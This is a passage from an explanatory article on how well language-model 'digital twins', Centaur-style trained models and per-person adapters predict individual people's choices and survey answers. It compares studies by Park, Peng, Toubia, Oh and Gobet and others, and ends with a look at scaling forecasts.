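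Only the participant's choices count towards the loss. The model reads text such as "You win 8 points" but isn't scored on predicting it. Ordinary pretraining would score every word, and most words in these documents come from the experimenter or the slot machine. A model could then greatly reduce its loss by learning how psychologists phrase instructions, without learning anything about the participant.

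Centaur has the same weights for everyone, so it contains no stored model of any particular person. It becomes a model of one person only as it processes that person's session. On trial 1 it can base its prediction only on what people usually do. By trial 4 its input includes this participant abandoning a machine after one poor result, so it can predict that they will switch quickly again. This is still conditioning, but on observed behaviour instead of a self-description.

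According to Oh and Gobet, Centaur predicted new participants better than cognitive models that psychologists had designed for those tasks. In their own results, further training on Psych-101 reduced the average loss of a model with only 0.6 billion weights from 0.731 to 0.528 on new participants, close to the 0.524 of their reproduction of Centaur. That reduction means the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to a participant's real choice rose from about 48% to 59%.

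The method has more trouble with unfamiliar experiments. All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's trained models beat the best untrained one, which had 14 billion weights, on new participants in the Psych-101 experiments, but only three beat it on 18 experiments from outside the collection. Size alone doesn't explain the drop, because most of the fourteen were smaller than the untrained model and still beat it on the familiar experiments. Much of what they learned therefore seems to be about how people behave in particular kinds of experiment.

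Training can also improve a model's score without capturing how individuals differ. Park and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion weights on their participants' answers. In the economic games, its average error was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. A single answer for everyone can beat the average choice when the score is the absolute error. For example, if most people split the money evenly and a few keep all of it, always predicting an even split gives a lower error than always predicting the average.

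### Does Centaur use the experiment or a shortcut?

Bowers and colleagues, among others, objected in 2025 that a good fit to people's choices does not show that a model uses the information people used. In the slot machine example, the model could arrive at a 70% chance for F on trial 4 in two ways, both of which would reduce the loss. It might use the points, since the participant had a reason to prefer F after just winning 5 points there and only 2 on J. Or it might ignore the points and rely on having learned that people tend to press the same key twice in a row.

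Oh and Gobet set out the possibilities by splitting what the model reads into four parts:

P(next choice | instructions, stimuli, feedback, past choices)

The most extreme version of the criticism is that past choices alone are enough and the other three parts add nothing. There is some evidence for this. In 2025, Xie and Zhu cut the text given to Centaur down to the history of choices, and Liu and Ding tried removing the instructions, among other changes. According to Oh and Gobet's summary of these studies, Centaur kept most of its accuracy. But each study covered only four experiments.

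A slightly weaker version of the criticism is that the model might use the recurring pattern of stimulus, key press and feedback to find the earlier choices, without using what the stimuli and feedback were. Oh and Gobet tested this on roughly 30 experiments by keeping the sentences but replacing their content with placeholders. The text still showed that the participant had looked at something, pressed R and received feedback, but not what they had looked at or whether R was correct. By Oh and Gobet's measure, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned, and it made their predictions worse than chance.

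They conclude that past choices can't explain the models' accuracy. This seems right for the extreme version, but the size of the drop is harder to interpret. A model that only lacked information could guess and score at chance. Doing worse than chance means making confident predictions that turn out wrong, and placeholders may cause that because the models never saw anything like them in training. So some of the 75.7% drop may come from the strange text.

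Another of their tests avoids this problem by shuffling the order of earlier trials, which leaves every sentence intact. Shuffling made no difference in an experiment with independent trials, but it did in one where the participant's earlier responses determined what came next. A model that mainly copied the last key press would probably have done worse in both. This is good evidence that the models respond to how a task works, though it comes from only two experiments.

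Oh and Gobet still concede a large part of the criticism. They say that models like Centaur are not theories of cognition, because they don't explain how a person arrives at a choice. They would use such models to estimate the irreducible error, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories could improve. Oh and Gobet's models all score similarly on Psych-101, so they may have reached the limit of what anyone could predict. However, Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the limit may instead come from the learning method, which was the same for all the models.

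It doesn't matter much whether a model reproduces Ruth's thinking if a shortcut predicts her choices. But a shortcut based on her recent choices needs those choices to be of the same kind as the one being predicted. Knowing that she tends to press the same key twice helps predict the next trial of the same experiment, but probably not what she'll do with the invoices.

Researchers may also have less need to choose between accuracy and explanation than the dispute suggests. Oh and Gobet describe GeCCo, a system by Rmus and colleagues (2025) in which a language model writes small cognitive models as computer code. These models matched or beat Centaur, and a psychologist can read them. Researchers can also set the models' parameters, such as how quickly someone learns from a bad result, separately for each person.

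### Giving one person their own parameters

Parameters that belong to one person provide somewhere to store what a model has learned about them, so that it does not have to reread their history every time. The smallest version is an embedding, a short list of numbers for each person. A simple model of this kind estimates

P(yes) = σ(b + u · v)

where u is the person's list, v is a list of the same length that describes the question, and b reflects how often people in general say yes. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

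Suppose the fraud question has b = −1 and v = (0.8, 0.6). An average person, with u = (0, 0), has a σ(−1) ≈ 27% chance of saying they would report. If Ruth's numbers are (1.2, −0.5), then u · v = 0.96 − 0.30 = 0.66, and her chance is σ(−0.34) ≈ 42%. Recommender systems use similar models to predict which films someone will like. The method needs only a modest number of answers from Ruth because other people's answers have already determined what the numbers mean. For the same reason, it can represent only differences from the average that appeared in other people's answers. If Ruth has an unusual reason for staying quiet, her two numbers can't represent it.

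An adapter gives each person far more parameters. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. The usual kind of adapter, called LoRA, leaves a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8, the size Centaur used, adds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. Centaur has a single set of adapters for everybody, but a company could train one set per customer and swap them in as needed. Full fine-tuning, the most thorough option, lets Ruth's data change every weight in the model.

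An adapter with more parameters can capture more about Ruth, but it needs more data to train. If it has only a hundred of her decisions to learn from, a large adapter can memorise them and predict new ones poorly. Per-person training therefore works best when each person has thousands of similar decisions on record.

Online chess is close to an ideal case for modeling one person. McIlroy-Young's *Mimetic models* describes a project to predict which move a specific player will make in a given position. The project grew out of the same line of research as Maia, a neural network that plays like a human. An ordinary chess program looks for the best move, whereas Maia is trained on positions from real games to predict the move the human made, including mistakes. After training on hundreds of millions of positions, it captures how people at different levels play.

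Suppose a researcher wants to model Anna, a hypothetical club player with 2,000 games online. At 35 moves each, those games contain 70,000 of her decisions. The researcher could start with a network that predicts players of her strength, continue training it on her first 1,800 games, and keep the last 200 for testing. For each of the 7,000 test positions, the network ranks the legal moves. Its move-matching accuracy is the share of positions where its top-ranked move is the one Anna played.

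Suppose, again using invented figures, that the personal model matches 3,780 of her moves, or 54%, and the original network matches 3,500, or 50%. The 54% measures how predictable Anna's moves are, but only the extra 4 points come from tailoring the model to her. Much of that gain might come from her openings. If she begins every game with the same eight moves, the personal model can memorise them, so the researcher should also report accuracy on later positions.

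Test-retest consistency is harder to measure here than in a survey. Anna sees the same opening positions repeatedly, but those are the positions where memorising works. A position from the middle of a game may never come up twice, so nobody can check whether she would make the same move again. So we could know that the personal model is right 54% of the time without knowing whether the best possible predictor would be right 56% or 80% of the time.

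McIlroy-Young uses the term "mimetic model" for any system that simulates how a specific person would behave in new situations, and warns that such a model cannot be fully anonymised. He also points out that if a model of a particular player became popular, opponents could practise against it and then beat the real person more easily. This would also be a useful test of the model. If practising against Anna's model helped people beat her more than practising against a general model did, the personal training would have captured something that matters about how she plays.

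The success of such models in chess would be weak evidence that a model could predict how Ruth would respond to discovering a fraud. Anna has made tens of thousands of decisions under the same rules, and the board shows nearly everything relevant to each one. Ruth may never have discovered a fraud before, and her record may leave out much of what would sway her.

Writing also leaves a long record. McIlroy-Young describes an experiment in which researchers used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to imitate the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his permission. For each of five questions, people tried to tell Dennett's answer from four of the model's. Ordinary participants got 1.2 right on average, when guessing would get 1, and experts on his work got about half. The imitation is impressive, but like the test with the volunteer's private messages, the experiment shows only that a model can sound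 like someone.

### Correcting a twin with real answers

Suppose the building firm has asked 200 employees the same 40 questions and wants to know how each would answer a 41st, which it has asked nobody. It could build a twin of each employee and ask the twins the new question. But twins have systematic biases, and Ruth's may predict too often that she would say she'd report a colleague.

*SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the twins differently. The twins can answer all 41 questions, so the firm can measure how their answers to the new question relate to their answers to the other 40. It then assumes the same relationship holds among the employees and applies it to their real answers to predict their answers to the new one.

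The version that worked best overall uses ridge regression. It chooses a list of coefficients β, one for each of the 40 questions, to minimise

(1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ · β)² + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

where n is the number of twins, xᵢ is twin i's answers to the 40 questions, and yᵢ is its answer to the new one. The last term discourages large coefficients, which would otherwise tend to fit accidental patterns among the twins. The prediction for Ruth is then x · β, where x is her own set of real answers.

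For simplicity, suppose only two questions matter. Among the twins, willingness to report the fraud rises by 0.6 standard deviations for each standard deviation of agreement with "rules matter even when nobody gets hurt". It falls by 0.3 for each standard deviation of agreement with "I would never get a colleague into trouble". Ruth's real answers are 1 standard deviation above the average employee's on the rules question and 0.5 above on the loyalty question. Her predicted answer is 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45 standard deviations above average. Her twin's answer to the fraud question affects this prediction only as one of the 200 data points used to find the coefficients.

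Fan and colleagues first tested this on film ratings. They built twins of 500 users, each from that user's ratings of up to 250 films, and predicted the ratings of 250 others, hiding one film at a time. The twins' direct predictions had an average correlation of 0.349 with the real ratings. Adding the user's ratings of the other test films to the prompt raised that to 0.406. Giving the same ratings to the ridge regression raised it to 0.516. Because the regression predicted the ratings better with the same added information, the language model had not made full use of what was in its prompt.

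They then tried 13 kinds of twin built from Twin-2K-500, the survey dataset behind the normalised accuracy of 0.88. The best of their ten correction methods improved the correlation for every kind of twin, though some of the others made it worse for some kinds. One twin had received further training on 500 participants' survey answers. Its direct predictions were almost useless, with a correlation of 0.058, but after correction it had the highest correlation of all, 0.299. That still accounts for only about 9% of the variance between people, but it shows that a model can learn how people's answers relate to each other while being very bad at predicting any one person's answers.

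Under the paper's mathematical assumptions, part of the method's error shrinks as the firm adds employees and questions, or asks each twin the same question several times and averages the answers. The rest arises because answers to different questions are related differently among twins than among people, and collecting more of the same data does not remove it.

That second part is a concern because twins tend to be too coherent. Park and colleagues found that the average correlation between pairs of survey answers was 0.12 among real people, 0.21 among the twins with the most information, and 0.36 among twins built from demographics. Real people hold odd combinations of views more often than twins do. If the twins exaggerate how closely loyalty and whistleblowing go together, SYN-DIGITS will give Ruth's loyalty too much weight. It could still put employees in roughly the right order, and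 so score well on correlation.

The method is most useful when no human has answered the new question. If a hundred of Ruth's colleagues had already answered it, the firm could estimate the coefficients from their answers and would not need twins for that step. The correction relies on questionnaire answers, so it can't account for a difference between what Ruth would say and what she would do unless some of the data records what people did.

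### A model that keeps learning from its owner

A model of a person also goes out of date. McIlroy-Young imagines a tutoring company that uses models of its tutors to answer emails. A client notices a sudden change of tone because nobody has updated the model. In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern (2025) proposes a personal model that never stops training. The proposal has no experiment behind it, and Gwern rates confidence in it only as "possible".

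The model would first train on everything available about its owner, such as emails, chat logs and notes. It would then keep updating its weights by predicting each new piece of text the owner produces, a technique called dynamic evaluation. When its prediction of what the owner would want was uncertain, it would prompt the owner for an answer and train on the reply, so that the owner need not answer the same question again.

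Gwern argues that a prompt, however long, isn't enough to model one person. A lifetime of reading and correspondence doesn't fit in it, and a correction made in one session is lost by the next. Gwern's more fundamental argument is that examples in a prompt mostly help a model work out which of its learned patterns applies, so they don't help much if it never learned the right one. Gwern reports that putting 100,000 tokens of Gwern's own writing in the prompt doesn't make a chatbot write like Gwern, and attributes this partly to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

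The essay acknowledges that models often make worse use of a fact stored in their weights than of the same fact in the prompt. For example, a model trained on "A is B" may fail to conclude that B is A. Gwern proposes having the model rewrite the owner's data in many forms, and make up questions and answers about it, before training on the result. Mixing in some older general text should keep the model from losing its other abilities. Adapters would probably be enough at first, but Gwern expects an owner's records, including the rewritten versions, to reach billions of tokens, at which point full fine-tuning may work better. The system would probably cost more than $1,000 a month.

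The plan to ask questions is the part most relevant to Ruth. Gwern thinks that recording someone's daily life is less useful than it sounds, because people rarely do anything unusual. Park and colleagues seem more hopeful, citing earlier work which suggests that a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use can predict their later behaviour accurately. Both could be right. A model trained on ten years of Ruth's emails might predict very well which invoices she will approve on Tuesday, while the emails might contain nothing about what she does when an invoice is fake. The model could ask her, but her reply would be a stated choice, subject to the optimism people show when they predict their own good deeds.

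Gwern also wants the model to produce what its owner would have produced, "but with higher quality", and wants the owner to judge the results. This is slightly different from prediction. Suppose Ruth tends to put off awkward conversations. An accurate model of her would leave the fraud unreported for weeks, while one that improved on her might report it the same afternoon, and she might well prefer the second. If the model is trained on her approval, it will drift towards the person she would like to be.

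## How accurate are models of individuals now?

Researchers have tried most of these methods on real people, and the results appear to conflict. In one study, twins gave the same answer as their human 73% of the time, while the humans repeated their own answers 80% of the time. In another, twins given more than 500 answers from each person captured the differences between people only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.2. In a third, telling the model about a participant made almost no difference.

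These findings can all be true because the studies tested different things. Some studies gave the model a person's whole life story, while others gave it little more than an age and a nationality. Some of the new questions closely resembled ones the person had already answered. And some scores mostly measure how well a model predicts what people in general say.

### Attitudes, after a two-hour interview

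The 73% comes from the interview study described earlier, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026). The researchers asked twins of 1,052 Americans 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey about politics, religion, family and similar subjects. The last column of the table below scores each predictor on a scale from 0% (always giving the most common answer) to 100% (matching the person's own consistency).

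| Predictor | Same answer as the person | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | 0.44 | – |
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Twin with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

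The twins that had only demographics were barely better than the commonest answer, while the best-informed ones closed about two-thirds of the gap. (The true share may be lower, since the best possible predictor can be more accurate than a person is consistent.)

People usually quote this study's normalised accuracy as 0.85, which comes from the original version. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite similar figures of 0.83 for twins given the interview and 0.86 for twins given both the interview and survey answers. They also cite 0.74 for twins given only demographics, so most of the 0.85 could be reached without an interview.

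Park and colleagues compared the twins that scored 72.8% with an older statistical method, gradient-boosted decision trees, which predicted each answer from the person's demographics and other survey answers. The trees were right 72.6% of the time, but they had learned from about 840 other participants' answers to the same question, and the twins had seen none of those. With only 200 people's answers to learn from, the trees scored 69.8%, about the same as the interview twins. So a language model may add little if a researcher has already asked several hundred people the question. It is much more useful when nobody has answered the question yet.

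Training a language model on other participants' answers raised its accuracy to 75.2%, but only when the model also had each person's interview and survey answers. With the same training and only demographics, it reached 62.2%. The gain therefore depended mostly on detailed information about the individual.

For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also had the twins assign a probability to every possible answer, which is closer to the task of estimating how likely Ruth is to report her colleague. The probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 30% probability were right about 30% of the time. A forecaster could also be well calibrated just by using each answer's share in the whole sample as its probability. The best-informed twins had a squared error 28% lower than such a forecaster's, while twins with only demographics had one 3% lower.

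These are the strongest reported results for predicting individuals' attitudes, and they should be independently replicated. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the study afterwards.

### A correlation of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.2

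The same twins also filled in a personality questionnaire with scores for five traits. The best-informed twins' scores correlated 0.86 with the participants' scores. When participants took the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, their own scores correlated 0.95.

This is much higher than the correlation of 0.2 reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), but the two numbers measure different things. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated their correlations within each person, which shows how well the twin predicts which of Ruth's traits are high and which are low. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people, one question at a time.

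People's profiles resemble each other, so a predictor can easily get a high within-person correlation without using any information about the person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the average trait scores of 2,058 Americans on a scale from 1 to 5: 4.00 for agreeableness, 3.93 for conscientiousness, 3.75 for openness, 2.87 for extraversion and 2.71 for neuroticism. Suppose Ruth scores 3.8, 4.4, 3.2, 3.0 and 2.9 on the same traits. A predictor that gives everybody the average scores would have a within-person correlation of 0.80 for her.

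The 0.86 should be compared with the 0.73 that Park and colleagues' twins reached with only demographics. Those twins' average error was 0.65 points, the same as from predicting the average for everybody. The average error was 0.47 for the best-informed twins and 0.30 for participants' own retest. The extra information clearly helped, though less than 0.86 suggests.

Park and colleagues also report correlations across people in a supplement. For the interview twins, the personality correlation was 0.83 within a person and 0.56 across people. The participants' own retest correlation across people was 0.86. The figure to compare with Peng and colleagues' 0.2 is the 0.56, which is still much higher, so the choice of measure explains only part of the difference between the two studies.

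Average error has a similar problem. If most people's scores on a trait lie between 3 and 4, a predictor that always says 3.5 will be off by half a point or less for most of them. It will be off by 2 points for somebody who scores 1.5, but so few people score that low that their errors barely raise the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* checked for this by evaluating predictions separately for people with low, middling and high trait scores. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, read a person's Facebook posts and answered a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person.

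The models were more accurate for people near the middle of a trait. For people at the extremes, they often gave estimates too close to the middle, or did well at one end of the trait and badly at the other. Reading a person's posts did not consistently make the models more accurate, and neither did reading more of them. The model in the 2015 study, which judged personality from Facebook Likes better than friends did, had learned from other volunteers which Likes go with which traits, whereas these models had to interpret posts without that kind of training.

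Correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins given richer data might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order, but each answer is still off by one point. In their study, the results for a question about lack of control were similar: richer data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

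The second set of twins would be much more useful for finding out which employees feel least in control, but the two sets would be about equally good for predicting what number a particular employee will give.

### Choices with money at stake

Survey answers and personality scores are self-reports. The five economic games that Park and colleagues' participants played for real money are closer to actual choices, and giving the twins more than demographics didn't make their predictions of these games more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins given only demographics and 0.29 for twins given the most information. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by an average of 0.21 when they were retested.

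An earlier version of the study reported a normalised score of 0.66 on the games, according to Kinzinger and Hartmann. Most of that score seems to have come from knowing how people typically play. Across people, the interview twins' choices correlated at only 0.11 with the participants' choices, so they accounted for about 1% of the differences between players. When the participants were retested, their choices correlated at 0.44 with their original ones, which suggests that about 44% of the differences were stable enough to predict.

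The twins' choices seem to have stayed close to the model's default. In the trust game, a player can send money to a stranger, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. Participants sent 68% of their money on average. A twin with no information about anyone sent 50%, and the best-informed twins sent 52%. In another game, players could keep their money or put it into a shared pot. Participants put in 74%, the uninformed twin 50%, and the best-informed twins 56%.

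On average across the five games, the twins favoured profitable choices too strongly, but not in the trust game. Strangers returned 47% of the tripled amount, so sending everything would have earned a player the most, but the twins sent less than people did.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, the extra information did improve the group forecast. Participants cooperated 64% of the time, compared with 98% for twins given only demographics and 70% for the best-informed twins. But a forecast of the overall rate can be nearly right even when many of the predictions for individuals are wrong.

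The trained models in the last section did predict actual choices in experiments fairly well, but they were given what the same participant had just done in the same experiment. Park and colleagues' twins were given only what people said about their lives. Ruth's employer would have only that kind of information if it tried to predict from an interview whether she would report a fraud.

### Questions on which people reason badly

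Twins also do poorly on questions that the model can answer correctly but people can't. Toubia and colleagues built the Twin-2K-500 dataset from surveys that took each participant about two and a half hours in total. They gave a model most of each person's answers and held back their answers to 88 questions, which came from 16 well-known experiments on human judgement and a study of what people would buy at various prices.

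In one of the experiments, one of two outcomes is more likely than the other, and participants repeatedly guess which will come next. The best strategy is to pick the more likely outcome every time. About 30% of people did this, compared with all of the twins. When asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of twins gave the correct answer of 54. Another question described a flu that kills 10% of people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins.

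When nearly all the twins give the same answer, their answers don't distinguish one person from another, however much information the model has about each person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated the test with other models, some of them more recent. Across the five models for which it gives a figure, the share of twins that refused the vaccine ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%.

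The twins can fail in these ways and still have an overall accuracy of 71.7%. Toubia and colleagues compared that figure with random answers, which scored 59.2%. But a model given no information about Ruth could still beat random answers by using general patterns in how people respond. The study did not test such a model, or one given only demographics. Zhang and Ma found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0% on the same tasks, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. On about half of the tasks, they could not distinguish the correlation from that of random answers.

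### New questions for the same people

Peng and colleagues ran a much harder test on the same panel. A team of 23 researchers designed 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. The studies drew 1,784 of the original participants. The researchers then put the same questions to the participants' twins, which had all of the more than 500 earlier answers, and compared the twins' responses with the participants' on 164 outcomes.

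In this study, twins given the full 500 answers reached an average correlation of 0.197, compared with 0.145 for twins given only 14 demographic facts. The full answers therefore raised the correlation by about 0.05 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Twins with no personal information still reached 0.080, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model could predict the effect of the wording.

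The twins were also too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given all of a person's data gave answers that were on average 0.252 away from that person's, but only 0.175 away from those of a twin given no personal data. Peng and colleagues compare the answer given without personal data to a prior belief, which the data moved in the right direction but not far enough.

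Park and colleagues ran a version of the same check on 200 of their participants and found the opposite. Their best-informed twins agreed with the person 73% of the time and with an uninformed twin 64% of the time. Their twins given only demographics were closer to the uninformed twin, as Peng and colleagues' twins were.

One likely reason for the difference is how relevant the person's record was to the new questions. The two-hour interviews covered many of the same subjects as the General Social Survey, such as work, family and politics, so a twin could often infer an answer. A personality test provides much less evidence about whether somebody will accept an algorithm that screens job applicants. The question about lack of control was an exception in Peng and colleagues' study, probably because the earlier questionnaires had asked about anxiety and depression.

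Zhang and Ma had twins predict people's personality answers from different parts of each person's record. The parts most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as the whole record, and demographics alone did much worse.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's results fit this explanation too. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed German households for 41 years and covers work, family, possessions and how people spend their time. In 2023 it recorded more than 900 answers per person. They held back 183 questions and gave the models increasing numbers of answers to the others. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the correlation in Peng and colleagues' study.

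Here the held-back questions came from the same survey as the information about the person. If someone says she is retired and lives alone, a twin can predict a lot about her working hours and household. Accuracy and correlation both rose as the twins received more answers, but most of the benefit came before the last quarter of the answers, which were to the questions on which people differed least. The twins were also more accurate with the raw list of questions and answers than with a written summary of the person.

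To predict what Ruth would say about reporting a colleague, a firm should therefore care more about whether she has answered questions on rules, loyalty and her managers than about how much it knows about her. Even then, her answer would probably be hard to predict. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and their digital twins seemed more likely than people to give that answer.

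Some people are also easier to predict than others. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues found the same pattern for education. When their twins had only demographics, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 percentage points. It fell to 2.7 points for the twins given the most information. That is no larger than the 3.5-point gap in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers, so some of the remaining difference may be irreducible error.

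### A few facts about a participant

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that personal details made almost no difference to how well a model predicted a person's responses. The paper introduced Psych-201, a larger successor to the collection of experiments used to train Centaur, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Before each participant's session, the researchers placed a short imaginary interview giving the person's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers on record. They then checked whether the interview raised the probability the model gave to what the person did.

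The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, depending on the model. It was small even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter. Binz and colleagues conclude that describing a person to a model may make its answers look more human without helping it predict that person.

This agrees with the other studies, in all of which demographics added little. It is weaker evidence against richer descriptions, because few participants in psychology experiments provide anything as detailed as a two-hour interview. The test also made it hard for personal information to improve the predictions. By the middle of a session, the model has seen dozens of the participant's own choices, which probably reveal more than a date of birth does. Many of the tasks also depend little on such facts. In one, participants decide whether strings of letters such as "bloodshed" and "bunkpunk"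 are English words, and knowing that a participant is 35 would probably help the model little.

### How many people could twins replace?

Market researchers would accept imperfect twins if the twins let them survey fewer people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* tests whether they do. Suppose a company has a twin of each customer and wants to know its customers' average answer to a new question. It could ask all the twins and a sample of the customers, then use the sample to estimate the twins' average error and correct for it.

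The correction removes the twins' overall bias, but how much it saves depends on the correlation across people, ρ. In the ideal case, with a very large number of twins and a correction that gives them exactly the right weight, the company needs

n × (1 − ρ²)

customers to match the precision of an ordinary survey of n. With a correlation of 0.2, a survey of 1,000 people shrinks to 960. With a correlation of 0.6, it shrinks to 640.

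This is why a twin panel can get the average right and still barely reduce the number of real people a survey needs. If instead every twin's answer is one point too high, the average is wrong, but a small sample of real people is enough to correct it.

The study reconstructed 12 behavioural experiments from Twin-2K-500 and found that digital twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which people differed from the average. It then examined an experiment on what Democrats and Republicans think the other side believes about them, where knowing a person's party should help. Newer models and richer descriptions improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the number of human participants needed. With a small human sample, the correction was often too uncertain to make the estimate more precise.

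### The results side by side

| Test | What the model had | What it predicted | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, attitudes (1,052 Americans) | Two-hour interview and survey answers | 150 survey questions on related subjects | Demographics 60.4%, retest 79.5% | 72.8% the same |
| Park and colleagues, games (same people) | The same | Five games for real money | Error of 0.28 for the average choice | Error of 0.29 |
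| Toubia and colleagues (2,058 Americans) | Hundreds of survey answers | 88 questions, mostly from well-known experiments | Random answers 59.2%, retest 81.7% | 71.7% accuracy |
| Zhang and Ma (same dataset) | The same | The same | Random answers | 67.8–72.0% accuracy, most correlations below 0.30 |
| Peng and colleagues (1,784 of the same people) | More than 500 survey answers | 164 outcomes in 19 new studies | Demographics: accuracy 0.746, correlation 0.145 | Accuracy 0.748, correlation 0.197 |
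| Kinzinger and Hartmann (500 Germans) | Up to several hundred answers | 183 questions from the same survey | Twins with fewer answers | Best accuracy 78.8%, best correlation 0.590 |
| Binz and colleagues (Psych-201) | A few personal details, plus the session so far | The next response in an experiment | The same model without the details | Effects from −0.02 to 0.02 |
| *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Facebook users) | The person's posts | A personality questionnaire | The same model without the posts | No consistent improvement |
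| *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Twin-2K-500) | Survey answers | 12 behavioural experiments | Human data alone | Average effects often right, little information about individuals |

The accuracies in different rows are not comparable. Park and colleagues count only exact matches on attitude questions, while Peng and colleagues give credit for near misses, which is how their reported accuracy can be higher even though their twins are much weaker.

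The correlations across people are easier to compare, but they still differ greatly. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' best-informed twins reached 0.64, compared with 0.197 for Peng and colleagues. Part of the gap is statistical, because the 0.64 estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, which tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, while Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1.

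The newer model is probably not the main reason. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of their variations raised the average correlation above 0.232. The most likely explanations are therefore the questions and the interviews, but the studies can't separate their effects because no one has yet run the 19 new studies on twins built from two-hour interviews.

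## Does accuracy improve as models get larger?

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did little to improve the accuracy of Peng and colleagues' digital twins. This is weak evidence about scale, because commercial models also differ in their training data and post-training. In a more controlled test, Ziems and colleagues trained 85 models on the same source of web text with different amounts of compute, then measured how well each one predicted people.

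### The three tasks

The opinion task uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. In one example, the model is given the country, Bangladesh, and a few answers describing a woman who was born between 1981 and 1996, has a primary education, lives in a rural area and considers religion very important. The model then gives a probability to each possible answer about how important family is to her. Ziems and colleagues compare these probabilities with the spread of answers in the survey, so the task tests predictions about a group rather than about one woman.

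The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p / q), where p is the share of people who gave each answer and q is the model's probability for it. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the shares exactly. If 80% of a group say "very important" and 20% say "rather important", and a model gives each answer 50%, the divergence is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4) ≈ 0.19.

In the other two tasks, the model makes predictions about individuals. The behavioural task uses experiments from Psych-101, the collection that Centaur was trained on. In one experiment, a participant has won 80 points by pressing T, 81 by pressing Y and 61 by pressing P, and the model has to predict which key they will press next.

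The longitudinal task uses a long-running survey called Americans' Changing Lives. In the paper's example, a person spoke to friends or relatives on the phone two or three times a week in 1989 and 1994, and once a day in 2001 and 2011. The model is given these answers and related ones, such as how often the person attends religious services, and predicts the answer for 2019.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

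Accuracy is hard to forecast directly because a model's probabilities can improve a lot before its best guess changes. Log loss reflects that improvement, so Ziems and colleagues made their forecasts in two stages.

The first stage relates compute to loss. The 85 models share one architecture, and each used between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations in training. At each level of compute, the researchers trained models of several sizes, giving the larger ones less text to keep total compute the same. They then fitted a line to the results for each of the three tasks. The lines fit closely, with r², the share of the variation in loss that they account for, at 0.97, 0.88 and 0.85.

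The second stage relates loss to accuracy. The researchers measured the loss and accuracy of 35 existing open models with up to 70 billion weights and fitted a curve to the results. To forecast how much compute a given accuracy requires, they used this curve to find the matching loss, then used the first stage to find the compute that would produce that loss. The opinion task needs only the first stage, because the KL divergence is already the quantity they want to reduce.

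The two stages use very different models. Yi 1.5 34B, one of the 35 open models, has 34 billion weights and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. By the common estimate of 6 × weights × tokens, its training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than 7,000 times the compute of the largest models in the first stage. So the forecasts apply a slope from tiny models to models far outside the range where anyone measured it.

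Ziems and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the forecasts as rough magnitudes. They also cite earlier work in which an extrapolation to 300 times the compute was accurate to within 0.2%. All their models are base models, so the forecasts don't account for post-training.

### Three forecasts

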